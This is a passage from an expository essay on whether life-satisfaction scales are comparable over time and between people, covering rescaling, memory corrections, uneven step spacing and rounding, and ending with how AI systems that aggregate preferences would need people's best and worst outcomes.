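For example, Omar's answer fell from 8 to 6 even though his life improved from 60 to 65, because the top of his ladder rose from 70 to 95 while the bottom stayed at 20. Suppose this took five years. His old life would be at 5.3 on the new ladder, and allowing for a memory error of 0.12, he remembers it as 5.2.

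| | Omar's life now, in steps of his first ladder |
|---|---|
| His answer at face value | 6 |
| Shift only: 8 + (6 − 5.2 − 0.12) | 8.7 |
| Stretch only: 8 × 6 / (5.2 + 0.12) | 9.0 |
| True position: (65 − 20) / 50 × 10 | 9.0 |

Stretch gives the right answer only because the bottom of Omar's ladder did not move. If both ends had risen, and the top had risen more, the truth would have been between the two cases. This holds in general when life is improving, as long as people's idea of the best life rises at least as fast as their idea of the worst.

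### What the model assumes about memory

Prati and Senik estimated the memory error by asking roughly 1,600 Americans to rate their lives in January 2024, then asking them two weeks later what rating they had given. The ladder can hardly have changed in two weeks, so they attribute the average difference of 0.12 to memory. They then assume that people make the same average error when recalling five years back.

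To check this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall which income bracket they were in one year and two years earlier. The average error was about the same for both. But people can look up their income, or work it out from their job, and neither interval is close to two weeks or five years. In slides from a 2024 talk with the same title, Prati and Senik also reported that Americans asked twice, two weeks apart, to rate their lives five years ago gave averages of 5.47 and 5.43. These answers were consistent, but people could have misremembered in the same direction both times.

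This matters because, in the model, remembering the past as worse than it was looks the same as progress. Suppose neither Omar's life nor his ladder had changed, and he answered 8 both times, but he wrongly remembered his old life as a 7. The stretch-only formula gives 8 × 8 / 7.12 = 9.0, the same gain as before.

### Americans from 1959 to 2008

Prati and Senik combined Cantril's first survey, later Gallup polls archived at Cornell University, and the Gallup World Poll, and grouped the results into five-year periods. In every survey, people thought their lives had improved over the previous five years, by 0.74 of a step on average.

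| | 1959–63 | 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Rebuilt well-being, shift only | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| Rebuilt well-being, stretch only | 6.6 | 17.2 |
| Ends of the ladder, shift only | 0 and 10 | 5.6 and 15.6 |
| Ends of the ladder, stretch only | 0 and 10 | 0 and 24.2 |

All the figures except the average answers are in steps of the 1959 ladder. Well-being roughly doubles in one case and rises about 2.6-fold in the other, close to the growth in income per person. The small rise in the average answer coincides with changes of data source.

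Neither case is believable if taken literally. With stretching only, the average American's life in 2008 was far above the best life that Americans in 1959 thought possible for themselves. With shifting only, the worst possible life in 2008 was nearly as good as the average life in 1959. Prati and Senik also call the assumptions implausibly extreme and advise against concluding that happiness more than doubled.

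The size of the gain depends heavily on the memory error, because the error enters the calculation nine times. In the shift-only case, the gaps between present and remembered ratings average 0.8 of a step per period. If people underrate their lives of five years ago by 0.8 instead of 0.12, the gain disappears. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found an increase, but an error of 0.6 lowers the 2004–08 figure to about 8.4. Their data for 1998 are also inconsistent. The table lists a present average of 7.10, a remembered average of 5.70 and a gap of 0.40, but the two averages are 1.40 apart. If 0.40 is right, the shift-only figure for 2004–08 falls from 12.7 to 11.7.

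### Lockdown, war and children

The correction can also lower estimates of well-being. In Germany, average life satisfaction was 7.61 in 2019 and 7.69 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. When researchers asked members of the same panel in 2022 to rate each of those years, the averages were 7.17 and 6.58. The model therefore gives a fall of about 0.6 in 2020, which did not appear in ordinary ratings because people had lowered their idea of a good year. But this result depends entirely on memory, and people may remember lockdown as worse than it felt. In France, where researchers asked for remembered ratings during the pandemic, the estimated fall in 2020 was only about 0.1.

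The most striking case is Ukraine, where the average answer on the ladder was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. But in 2023 Ukrainians rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56 on average. The stretch-only formula puts their well-being in 2023 at 4.66 × 4.67 / 6.68 = 3.26 on the 2018 ladder, and the shift-only formula puts it at about 2.7. It seems far more likely that Ukrainians lowered their standards than that the war left them as well off as before. Different people answered the two surveys, though, and millions left the country in between, so part of the difference could come from who remained.

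Parents report lower life satisfaction after having a child, which has long puzzled economists, since people choose to have children. In German data from the 1980s, a birth was associated with a fall of 0.15 in reported satisfaction. After correction, it was associated with a rise of 0.20 if the ladder only stretches, and of 0.05, which could be due to chance, if it only shifts. Perhaps new parents discover that the best possible life is better than they had thought, and so rate their own more strictly. But the result depends on the size of the memory error. Doubling the error to 0.24 leaves no detectable effect, and raising it to 0.6 makes the effect of a birth more negative than before the correction.

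Events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in the corrected German scores as in the ordinary ones, though still only about 2%. In a British panel, the corrected scores had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.60 with people's statements about whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago, compared with 0.34 for ordinary ratings. The British result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the corrected scores and the statements depend on how people remembered the past year on the same day.

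### Changing the scale instead of the answer

Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, gives one reason why a ladder might move. Suppose someone answers 8 and her life keeps getting better. She can see that she will soon run out of steps, and she may not want to claim that she has reached the best life possible, so she keeps answering 8. Her 8 then stands for a better life than it did before. Fabian calls any such change *scale norming*, another name for rescaling. Scale norming also works in the other direction, as with the woman with long COVID in the cognitive interviews.

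Fabian distinguishes it from adaptation, in which the feeling itself changes. Someone with a scarred arm who stops being embarrassed by it is more satisfied than she was just after the burn, so her higher rating is accurate. The two can also occur together. A person who decides during lockdown to be grateful for not being ill adopts a lower standard and may feel better because of it.

His best real-world example is Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand, which picks some applicants by lottery. The winners' incomes had typically risen, but they placed themselves no higher on a ladder from the poorest to the rich than the losers who had stayed behind. They did, however, place themselves 0.75 of a step above where they had been in Tonga.

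To see how often people's scales change, Fabian asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, and to rate their lives now and ten years ago. About 6% drew a large rise or fall but gave nearly the same number for both dates. Including those whose line and numbers moved in opposite directions, 13.6% gave answers that suggest a changed scale. Faulty memory doesn't easily explain the mismatch, since the line and the numbers both come from memory. But some of the 13.6% may have been careless, and someone whose scale has very wide steps between numbers could draw a large change without reaching the next number.

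*Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2022) uses a simpler memory. A British panel had asked people every year whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year before. Someone who rates their life 5 in both years but says they are more satisfied has presumably become a stricter rater. Kaiser found that people usually become stricter when something raises their satisfaction and more lenient when something lowers it, and that this shift is especially strong after unemployment or the death of a spouse. Ordinary ratings would then understate how much these events hurt. But correcting for the shift usually changes little, since most of Kaiser's estimates kept the same size even under strong assumptions, according to *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025).

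### Faulty memory, real adaptation or no gain

People's memories of their satisfaction don't agree well with what they reported at the time. In the early German data, according to Fabian, the correlation between last year's rating and this year's memory of it was only 0.5. *Alberto Prati*, a seminar notice from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, describes an analysis of 12 years of answers from over 27,000 people in the British panel. The analysis found widespread mismatches between people's yearly ratings and the changes they perceived, some of them due to biased recall.

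One source of bias is the belief that things must have improved. Fabian describes a 1989 study by Michael Ross in which students took a study-skills course that had no measurable effect. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the end remembered being a 4 at the start. If people believe that life generally gets better, they may downgrade the past in the same way, and a constant error of 0.12 would then be too small for five years.

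Easterlin's own explanation, that rising aspirations cancel the benefit of growth, is a form of adaptation. It also covers memories. Asked about the past, people think of their old income and judge it by what they want today, which makes it look worse than it felt. With c for a person's circumstances, a for their aspirations, h for how satisfied they feel and f for how they turn the feeling into a number, Prati and Senik write the two accounts as:

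- Adaptation: LS = f(h(c, a))
- Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), a)

Under adaptation, aspirations change how people feel, while under rescaling they change only the number people give. Both accounts predict flat ratings and a gloomy view of the past, so remembered ratings can't show which is right. Ordinary ratings are accurate only if there is no rescaling, and the corrected ones only if there is no adaptation. Prati and Senik think the truth is probably in between, which seems right, but that means the gain in the American data could be anything from almost zero to very large.

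A flat average may also be correct if most of the growth went to the rich, or if people care mainly about how they compare with others. But reported scores do sometimes rise. In *The Happiness Revolution in Europe*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) argue from people's own scores that Europe has undergone a lasting change in happiness. So even if the endpoints move, they don't always hide an improvement. Other economists, such as Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, dispute that the long-run trend is flat.

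### Testing the scale with events and decisions

Harrison looked for stretching without using people's memories. If the steps of the ladder have grown wider and losing a job hurts as much as ever, it should move people down fewer steps. He examined about 650,000 answers from a German panel between 1991 and 2022 for five events: unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. On average, their effects on reported satisfaction shrank by about 35%. For unemployment, the drop went from roughly 0.6 of a step to 0.3.

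If all of this comes from stretching, an average of 7.4 in recent years corresponds to about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. But the effects of separation and a partner's death didn't shrink, though Harrison's estimate for a partner's death in 2020–22 is too imprecise to settle the matter, ranging from 47% smaller to 72% larger. Unemployment may also actually hurt less than it did. The decline remained after taking people's income into account, which is odd if rising living standards stretch the scale. The method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, and Harrison calculates that if the scale had also moved down by about four steps, there would be no gain left.

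Another test checks whether ratings still predict people's decisions as well as they used to. Unhappy people are more likely to leave a job or a partner. The reasoning was that if people are getting happier but their ratings don't show it, low ratings should become a weaker predictor of such decisions. An exploratory analysis covering roughly 1990 to 2022 found that the link had not weakened and had perhaps become slightly stronger, which at first looked like evidence against rescaling.

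The main objection is that stretching the scale can make the link stronger. Suppose each unit of real satisfaction lowers the chance of leaving a partner by one percentage point, and a step on the ladder grows from one unit to two. Each step then lowers the chance by two points. An upward shift does predict a weaker link if the chance of leaving falls steeply at low levels of satisfaction and then levels off. So the result counts against an upward shift more than against stretching, and it is compatible with the shrinking effects that Harrison found.

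Divorce and changing jobs may also have become easier, which can alter the link even if the scale stays the same. People may compare their job with the jobs they could move to, so if those have improved as well, a worker whose own job has improved may be as ready to leave as before. Finally, in 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that when two groups differ in what a test measures, an equally strong link between the scores and an outcome usually means that the test works differently in the two groups. If people are happier now than in 1990, a constant link would therefore suggest that the scale has changed.

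### What to record at each wave

Gallup dropped the question about life five years ago from the World Poll in 2009 and brought it back in 2023, so for most countries there is a gap that no one can fill. Researchers starting a repeated survey should ask these questions from the first wave:

1. The ordinary question about life now, before the others, with the same wording and at the same time of year.
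2. Where the person stood at the time of the previous wave. An annual survey should ask about a year ago.
3. Where they stood two weeks ago, which gives an estimate of the memory error. Prati and Senik suggest that asking this once may be enough, but they warn against using their 0.12 outside Western countries. In a South African sample the error was about 0.45.
4. Whether they are more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as at the previous wave.
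5. Whether their idea of the best possible life is higher, lower or about the same as it was then, and likewise for the worst.
6. Two or three vignettes, identical in every wave.

When Prati and Senik asked Americans the fifth question, 42% said that their best possible life had risen over five years, 38% that it hadn't changed and 20% that it had fallen. About half said the worst possible life was unchanged. But the question's example, someone whose idea of a perfect income rises from $200,000 to $250,000, may have nudged people toward "higher", and inflation alone could explain such a rise. It would be better to leave the example out. Researchers can also collect the descriptions of scale points that Fabian proposed, which he suggests keeping to about 280 characters each.

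Surveys that interview new people each time are enough to correct national averages, but correcting individual ratings requires interviewing the same people again. For this, Prati and Senik start the scale at 1, because the stretch-only formula doesn't work at 0, and drop about the most extreme 1% of changes.

Suppose the average answer is 7.0 in two successive years, but in the second year people remember the first as 6.5, and the memory error estimated from the two-week question is 0.1. The remaining 0.4 could mean that people have become stricter, or that their memory is worse over a year than over two weeks. If their ratings of the same vignette characters have also fallen by about 0.4, faulty memory is an unlikely explanation, because rating a character doesn't require remembering anything. Adaptation remains possible, because people who now want more from life may also think the characters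 have less to be satisfied about.

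## Reading the distances between the endpoints

Suppose every correction worked, so that 0 meant an equally good life for everyone, 10 did too, and neither endpoint shifted over time. A city council could then tell who was better off. It still couldn't tell whether to move one person from 3 to 5 or another from 6 to 9. The second gain is larger if the steps are evenly spaced, but the first is larger if the steps near the bottom are twice as long as those near the top. The same problem arises when weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

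### How two averages swap places

Uneven steps can reverse the order of two averages, as they did for the two towns in the first section. An example with three answers shows when this can happen. In Ashby and Milton, people say they are "not too happy," "pretty happy" or "very happy," and a researcher scores the answers 0, 1 and 2.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
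| Ashby | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Milton | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.15 |

Milton looks happier. But if "pretty happy" is really three-quarters of the way up, at 1.5, Ashby's average is 1.45 and Milton's is 1.33.

The order of the averages can change because each town leads at a different step. Ashby has a larger share of people above the lower step (90% against 75%), and Milton has a larger share above the upper one (40% against 20%). Ashby has the higher average if the lower step is more than a third longer than the upper one. If one town had the larger share above both steps, it would have the higher average however long the steps were.

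The economists Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that even this safeguard fails, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. In a draft of the paper, Bond and Lang (2016) compare two groups. In group A, 20% answer "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". In group B, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. Group B has a smaller share giving the lowest answer and a larger share giving the highest, so no way of scoring the three answers can put A ahead.

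Researchers usually also assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If the boundaries between the answers are at 0 and 1, the fitted curve has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59 for group A, and an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68 for group B. Because B is more spread out, its least happy 13% are worse off than A's, although the unhappiest members of both groups give the same answer.

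Now replace each person's happiness x with −e^(−cx), where c is a positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the distances between unhappy people grow and those between happy people shrink. For a group with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is:

−exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

When c is 2, group A averages −0.74 and group B averages −0.76, so A is now happier on average. The order flips once c passes about 1.75. At that point, the distribution of happiness is still less skewed than that of American incomes, although its long tail is at the unhappy end.

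A similar formula can reverse which of two bell curves has the higher average whenever their spreads differ, and estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal. Bond and Lang conclude that researchers can almost never rank two groups by average happiness without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

In an appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In American data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as income per person rose, but the spread of happiness also narrowed. If differences among unhappy people count for more, this narrowing raises the average. The link between income and happiness disappears at a c of 0.68 and is positive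 above that, though it becomes statistically significant only at about 2. The Easterlin paradox could therefore disappear even if no endpoint had moved.

The argument proves that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely. It treats every spacing that keeps people in order as equally acceptable, including one in which the step from 0 to 1 is longer than all the others combined, though few people would describe their own ladder that way.

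### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore ask how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn a result, and how uneven they are in practice. Their measure, C, uses the gaps between neighboring answers, scaled so that they add up to 1:

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

The standard deviation of the gaps is largest when a single gap takes up the whole scale. For a scale with K answers, this maximum is √(K − 2) / (K − 1), or 0.3 for the ladder's eleven answers. C is the standard deviation divided by this maximum, so it is 0 if the gaps are equal and 1 if one gap takes up the whole scale. Ashby overtakes Milton when the gaps are 4/7 and 3/7, which gives a C of 0.14.

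On the ladder, C would be 0.2 if, for example, five of the ten gaps were four times as long as the other five. C measures only how uneven the gaps are, so someone with long gaps at the bottom can have the same C as someone with long gaps at the top, although the two would weigh gains to the worst off quite differently.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then moved sliders along a line until the distances between the numbers matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started at random positions so that the starting layout wouldn't influence the answers. Beforehand, participants had to copy an uneven arrangement to show that they understood the task, and 883 passed both this test and an attention check.

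The average C among these 883 people was 0.17, after corrections for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough and for the roughly 36% who said they had meant the steps to be equal. About another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Randomly placed sliders would give a C of about 0.3.

Three other methods gave broadly similar results:

- In an earlier British survey, Kaiser and Lepinteur told a random part of the sample to treat the steps as equal. Comparing their answers with everyone else's gave a C of 0.12.
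- Correa Mackliff asked people how large each gap seemed to them, which also gave 0.12.
- Comparing people's ratings of their own height and weight with the real figures gave 0.14 for height, and 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reject perfectly even spacing because all these estimates are clearly above zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since C can't be negative and any slip in placing a slider raises it. But the slider task may have led people to space the points more evenly than they did when they answered the question. In the 100 cognitive interviews described earlier, which Kaiser helped to run, people rarely said they spaced the points evenly.

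Age, sex, income and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the differences in C between people. Differences in where people's long steps fall may therefore average out when large groups are compared, as random differences in endpoints do, but not when two people are.

### Which published results survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the regressions in 73 papers on well-being published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025, producing 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven spacing that would change its sign, so that something associated with higher well-being became associated with lower, or the reverse.

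About 60% of the estimates can be reversed by some choice of spacing. The share falls to about 25% when C is no higher than the 0.15 to 0.20 found in the main survey.

The 25% figure overstates how fragile the research is. About four-fifths of the estimates are ones the papers never printed, for control variables such as age or family size that often have little effect. The estimates that the papers' conclusions depend on are more robust, and almost none of those significant at the 5% level changes sign under a plausible spacing. Estimates from natural experiments are also more robust than those from other designs.

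Statistical significance is easier to lose. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 stop being significant at a C between 0.15 and 0.20, but about 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stay significant under any spacing. A researcher who finds a p-value of 0.03 on a satisfaction scale should therefore treat the result as unsettled.

Economists who distrust happiness data have as much reason to distrust ratings of trust or willingness to take risks. Some choice of distances between the scale points could reverse 41% of the well-being estimates published in the five most prestigious economics journals, 58% of those for trust and 56% of those for risk.

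These tests change only the distances between answers, so they don't address Bond and Lang's objection about differences among people who give the same answer. To examine that objection, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people about their life satisfaction on both an ordinary scale and a continuous one, and got nearly identical regression results. People who choose the same step on an 11-point scale therefore seem to differ little. The differences could be much larger among people who answer "pretty happy" on a scale with only three or four answers, the kind most of Bond and Lang's examples come from.

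### What a job is worth in income

Adding up many people's interests requires knowing how the effects on them compare in size, as well as whether each effect is good or bad. For example, it requires knowing how many people's pay rises are worth as much as one person's job.

Nine of the papers include both unemployment and household income. The ratio of the two effects is the number of units of log income (2.7-fold increases) that would make up for unemployment. When Kaiser and Lepinteur allow a plausible amount of unevenness in the spacing, the average ratio ranges from 2 to 5. When they allow any spacing, it ranges from 1 to 10.

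Suppose a government can either find one unemployed person a job or raise other people's incomes by 10%, and that the estimates are causal. With a ratio of 2, the job is worth as much as raises for 21 people. With a ratio of 5, it is worth as much as raises for 52. A program that gave 30 people the raise would therefore be better than the job at a ratio of 2 and worse at a ratio of 5, though everybody agrees that both jobs and money are good.

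The range is narrower within a single large survey. Kaiser and Lepinteur analyzed ladder answers from 1.2 million Americans whom Gallup interviewed between 2008 and 2017. No spacing of the steps could reverse the sign of unemployment or income. With even steps, it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for unemployment at the median income of $54,000. At a C of 0.2, the amount could range from $186,000 to $312,000. The corresponding ratio for having a partner ranges from 0.70 to 1.46, or about $55,000 to $178,000 a year.

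Comparing the effect of a job with that of income is harder, because people either have a job or don't, while income varies continuously. Goff shows that a regression weights these two kinds of effect differently. Even if each person's scale has many, roughly even steps, the regression can overstate the effect of a yes-or-no change relative to that of a continuous one by a factor of up to two. In his simulations, the distortions were severe only when he made the effects implausibly large. He finds that the relative size of two continuous effects, such as those of income and commuting time, is easier to interpret.

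The steps can therefore be even enough to show that unemployment is bad for people but too uneven to put a money value on the harm. A researcher who reports a trade-off should give the range at a C of about 0.2 alongside the single figure. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide free software that calculates this range.

### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

Relabeling the steps assumes that a person who answers 9 is at least as well off as one who answers 8. Some people's answers violate even this assumption because they use only the bottom, middle and top of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, calls this *focal value rounding*.

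Suppose a woman would answer 7 if she used the whole scale, and her neighbor would answer 8. If both use only 0, 5 and 10, she answers 5 and he answers 10, so a difference of one step becomes five. A third person who uses the whole scale and answers 9 will seem less satisfied than the neighbor, despite being more satisfied. Changing the spacing between steps can't fix this, because a 10 from the neighbor means something different from a 10 from someone who uses every step.

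In a large Canadian survey, 26% of adults who hadn't finished high school answered 10, and 9% answered 5. Among those with education beyond high school, the shares were 20% and 4%. The same peaks appear among 15-year-olds with weak math scores in the PISA tests. These patterns fit Barrington-Leigh's explanation that the full scale is hard to use for people who aren't comfortable with numbers.

Nobody can see which respondents are rounding, since many people who answer 10 mean it. Barrington-Leigh's statistical model assumes two types of people, those who use every step and those who use only three. It estimates each person's chance of belonging to either type from their education and income. The model estimates that 14% of people in Canada and 11% in Australia round when rating their life satisfaction, and that 28% in Britain round when rating their job satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

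In theory, rounding can move an average by up to two points, as it would if everyone stood at 3 and answered 5. If 14% of people round, it can move the average by at most about 0.3 points. The real bias is usually smaller because some people round up and others round down. In Britain, rounding raised average job satisfaction from an estimated 5.3 to 5.5.

The effect on comparisons is more serious. In Canada, the estimated effect of log income on life satisfaction rose from 0.53 to 0.62 after the correction, and the estimated effect of finishing high school, at a given income, changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. In Australia, the income effect roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.21. In Britain, however, an estimated 31% of people rounded when rating their satisfaction with pay, and the correction changed the estimates very little.

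A larger income effect lowers every value that researchers express as an amount of income. If income's effect in the Gallup data were also 17% larger and unemployment's effect stayed the same, the $226,000 would fall to about $167,000. These corrections assume that there are exactly two types of people. The pattern in the raw answers is strong evidence that rounding happens, but weaker evidence about how common it is.

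### Comparing ratings with gambles

Another way to measure the distance between two lives is to see what risks people would take to get from one to the other. Economists call this the *standard gamble*. It relies on expected utility theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose Nadia rates her life 6. She can keep it for certain, or take a gamble that will leave her at 9 or at 2. An interviewer lowers the chance of ending up at 2 until she finds the two options equally good, which happens at 20%. Her utilities must then satisfy:

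u(6) = 0.2 × u(2) + 0.8 × u(9)

Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the interviewer can set u(2) to 0 and u(9) to 1, which makes u(6) equal to 0.8. If her utility rose evenly with her ratings, u(6) would be (6 − 2) / (9 − 2) = 0.57, and she would have accepted a 43% chance of the bad outcome.

If those were the worst and best lives available to her, range normalization would therefore score her present life at 0.57 from her ratings and 0.8 from her choices. Her ratings also imply that falling to 2 would be about 1.3 times as bad as rising to 9 would be good, whereas her gamble implies that it would be four times as bad.

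Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 297 British adults a rating task and a gambling task. Participants guessed how satisfied five imaginary people were with their lives. One loved everything about their work, family and sports, while another was too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants also chose between keeping one of these lives for certain and taking a medical gamble that would lead to a better or worse one. A random half did the gambles first, and the order made no systematic difference.

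The typical participant weighed a loss 2.2 times as heavily as a gain between neighboring lives, although the lives were rated as equally far apart. About 79% were averse to risk on average across the gambles that didn't involve death. Participants were even more cautious when they imagined choosing a policy for a whole population that included themselves, without knowing whether they would gain or lose, and typically weighed a loss about four times as heavily as a gain. This caution had no detectable link with political views.

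The figure of 2.2 is much less exact than it looks. The researchers offered a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life, then 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, down to one in a million, and took the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the last refusal and the first acceptance. Anyone who refused the 1 in 2 chance and accepted the 1 in 5 gets a ratio of 2.2, though their true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4. A person whose utility matched the ratings exactly could as easily refuse the first offer as accept it, but the method would count a refusal as considerable caution. The method therefore can't detect a mild departure from the ratings. The researchers' model of utility also fitted the choices of only 53% of participants well.

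Cooper and colleagues used the gambles to adjust Britain's average life satisfaction, which was 7.45 in 2023. They estimated the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread of answers. This was between 6.8 and 7.0 based on the personal gambles and between 5.7 and 6.5 based on the policy ones. To combine people's utilities, they scaled each person's to have the same standard deviation across the current British population, instead of setting everyone's worst to 0 and best to 1.

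Part of the gap may come from how people treat small chances. If they react to one in a million as though it were one in 500, as an extrapolation from earlier experiments suggests, the adjustment shrinks from 0.5–1.8 points to 0.3–0.7 points. Nobody has measured how people weigh chances below 1%, so the size of this correction is a guess.

Even a perfect gamble wouldn't show whether the steps of the rating scale are equal. Nadia may refuse the 43% chance because the steps from 2 to 6 are longer than those from 6 to 9, or the steps may be equal and she may dislike risking what she has. Cooper and colleagues stress that a scale can measure satisfaction in equal steps even if those steps aren't equal in utility. In 2018, Tessa Peasgood and colleagues removed risk from the choice by asking people to trade years of life for greater satisfaction, and found that utility departed only mildly from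 the ratings. This suggests that some of the caution is about risk, but the difference may also arise because Peasgood's participants had no shared descriptions of lives to go with the numbers.

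## Asking for best and worst outcomes on behalf of an AI system

An AI system that serves a whole city sometimes has to follow one policy for everybody. For example, a city might have to decide whether a system that answers tenants' questions should report illegal sublets to the housing office. Residents disagree, and some care far more than others. Several recent proposals would settle such questions by adding up people's values or by working out a fair bargain between people, and most of these methods require some information about each person's best and worst outcomes.

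### What each proposal has to know

The most direct proposal is a normalized vote. Each person's worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, and the system follows the policy with the highest total score. Economists call this *relative utilitarianism*. In *range voting*, a similar method, voters give each candidate a score from 0 to 1.

John (2025) proposes a looser version in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*. He wants artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to follow a process that responds to each person's values and how much they care. He mentions bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which people buy extra votes on an issue at a rising price. Any such process needs either a common unit for how much people care or a way to work without one.

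Bargaining rules differ in whether they need a person's best outcome. The *Nash solution* picks the outcome with the largest product of people's gains over their *fallback*, which is what each would get if bargaining failed. If Ben multiplies all his values by ten, every product rises tenfold and the rule still picks the same outcome, so it needs his fallback but not his best outcome. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* needs both, because it measures each person's gain as a share of the most they could gain, then makes these shares as equal as it can.

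*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions using two people who split a pie. A share x is worth x to the first person. The second is averse to risk, and the remaining share, 1 − x, is worth √(1 − x) to him. The Nash solution gives the first person two-thirds of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 62%. The second person does worse under Nash because even a small share gives him a large gain. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

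Researchers have started building both rules into AI systems. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to decisions such as whether to grant a loan, where the bank, the applicant and the regulator want different things. For each option, the system calculates (R − d) / (u* − d) for every party, where R is the party's expected payoff, d its fallback and u* its ideal payoff. It then picks the option whose lowest score among the parties is highest. The researchers wrote the payoffs themselves, so no real applicant had to state their best and worst outcomes. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers an AI intermediary toward the Nash solution, because models trained on transcripts of human negotiations got almost none of the available joint gain.

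Other methods never ask for endpoints:

- In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), a prompt tells a language model to list everyone with a stake and the possible actions, then simulate the deal they would reach under ideal conditions. The model has to guess what each party would love or dread.
- *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) has a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would like the proposal to move.
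- *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates how much weight people put on each feature of a transplant policy and scales each person's weights to add up to 1. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, though, the best conceivable policy then scores 1 for everyone and the worst scores 0, which is range normalization by another route.

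The companies that train language models mostly avoid the question too. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers and choose the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people disagree. Under ideal conditions, the standard way of turning choices into scores ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the share of the other answers that an answer beats, averaged over people. This is the rank part of range-frequency theory, and it has the same weakness. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A scores 0.6 and wins. If we then add a slightly worse copy of B, which everybody ranks just below B, A still scores 0.6, but B scores 0.7 and wins, because it beats A for 40% of people and the copy for everybody.

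Choices between pairs also hide how much people care. One choice from each person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split into halves with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two choices per person are enough to tell them apart under certain assumptions. They also describe guaranteed limits on how much average satisfaction a method can lose by relying on choices, a loss that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls distortion. These guarantees assume that everyone's value for every answer lies between 0 and 1. People can therefore differ in how much they care, but only up to a cap, and nobody has measured where that cap should be.

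### Ana, Ben and two policies

Suppose researchers could see everyone's position on the master scale from 0 to 100. Policy X puts Ana at 10 and Ben at 60. Policy Y puts Ana at 20 and Ben at 40. Ana's and Ben's worst outcomes are both at 0, and Ben's best is at 100. When the system asks Ana for her best outcome, she might think of the best she can realistically expect, at 40, or the best anyone could have, at 100.

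| What Ana takes as her best | Policy X (Ana + Ben) | Policy Y (Ana + Ben) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Y |
| 100 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | X |

Her reading of one phrase decides the policy for both of them, though neither policy has changed.

If Y is chosen over X, Ana gains 10 points and Ben loses 20. His loss is always 0.2 of his range. Her gain is 10 divided by the width of her range, so Y wins if her range is narrower than 50 points and X wins if it is wider. Because only the width matters, Y would still win by 0.05 if Ana took 30 as her worst and 70 as her best, although her scores would change. Shifting the whole scale can badly distort a happiness ranking but doesn't affect the result of a normalized vote, whereas stretching the scale can.

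If the question leads a city's residents to think of the lives they expect, those with poor prospects will tend to give narrow ranges, so their gains will count for more. Some people might welcome that, but it would be an unintended effect of the question's wording.

The Nash solution avoids this problem, but its result depends on each person's fallback. If Ana and Ben both have a fallback of 0, the products are 10 × 60 = 600 for X and 20 × 40 = 800 for Y, so Y wins whatever Ana takes as her best. If Ben's fallback is 30 instead, the products are 10 × 30 = 300 and 20 × 10 = 200, so X wins. When people bargain over a powerful AI system, the right fallback is often unclear, since a world without the system may not be an option.

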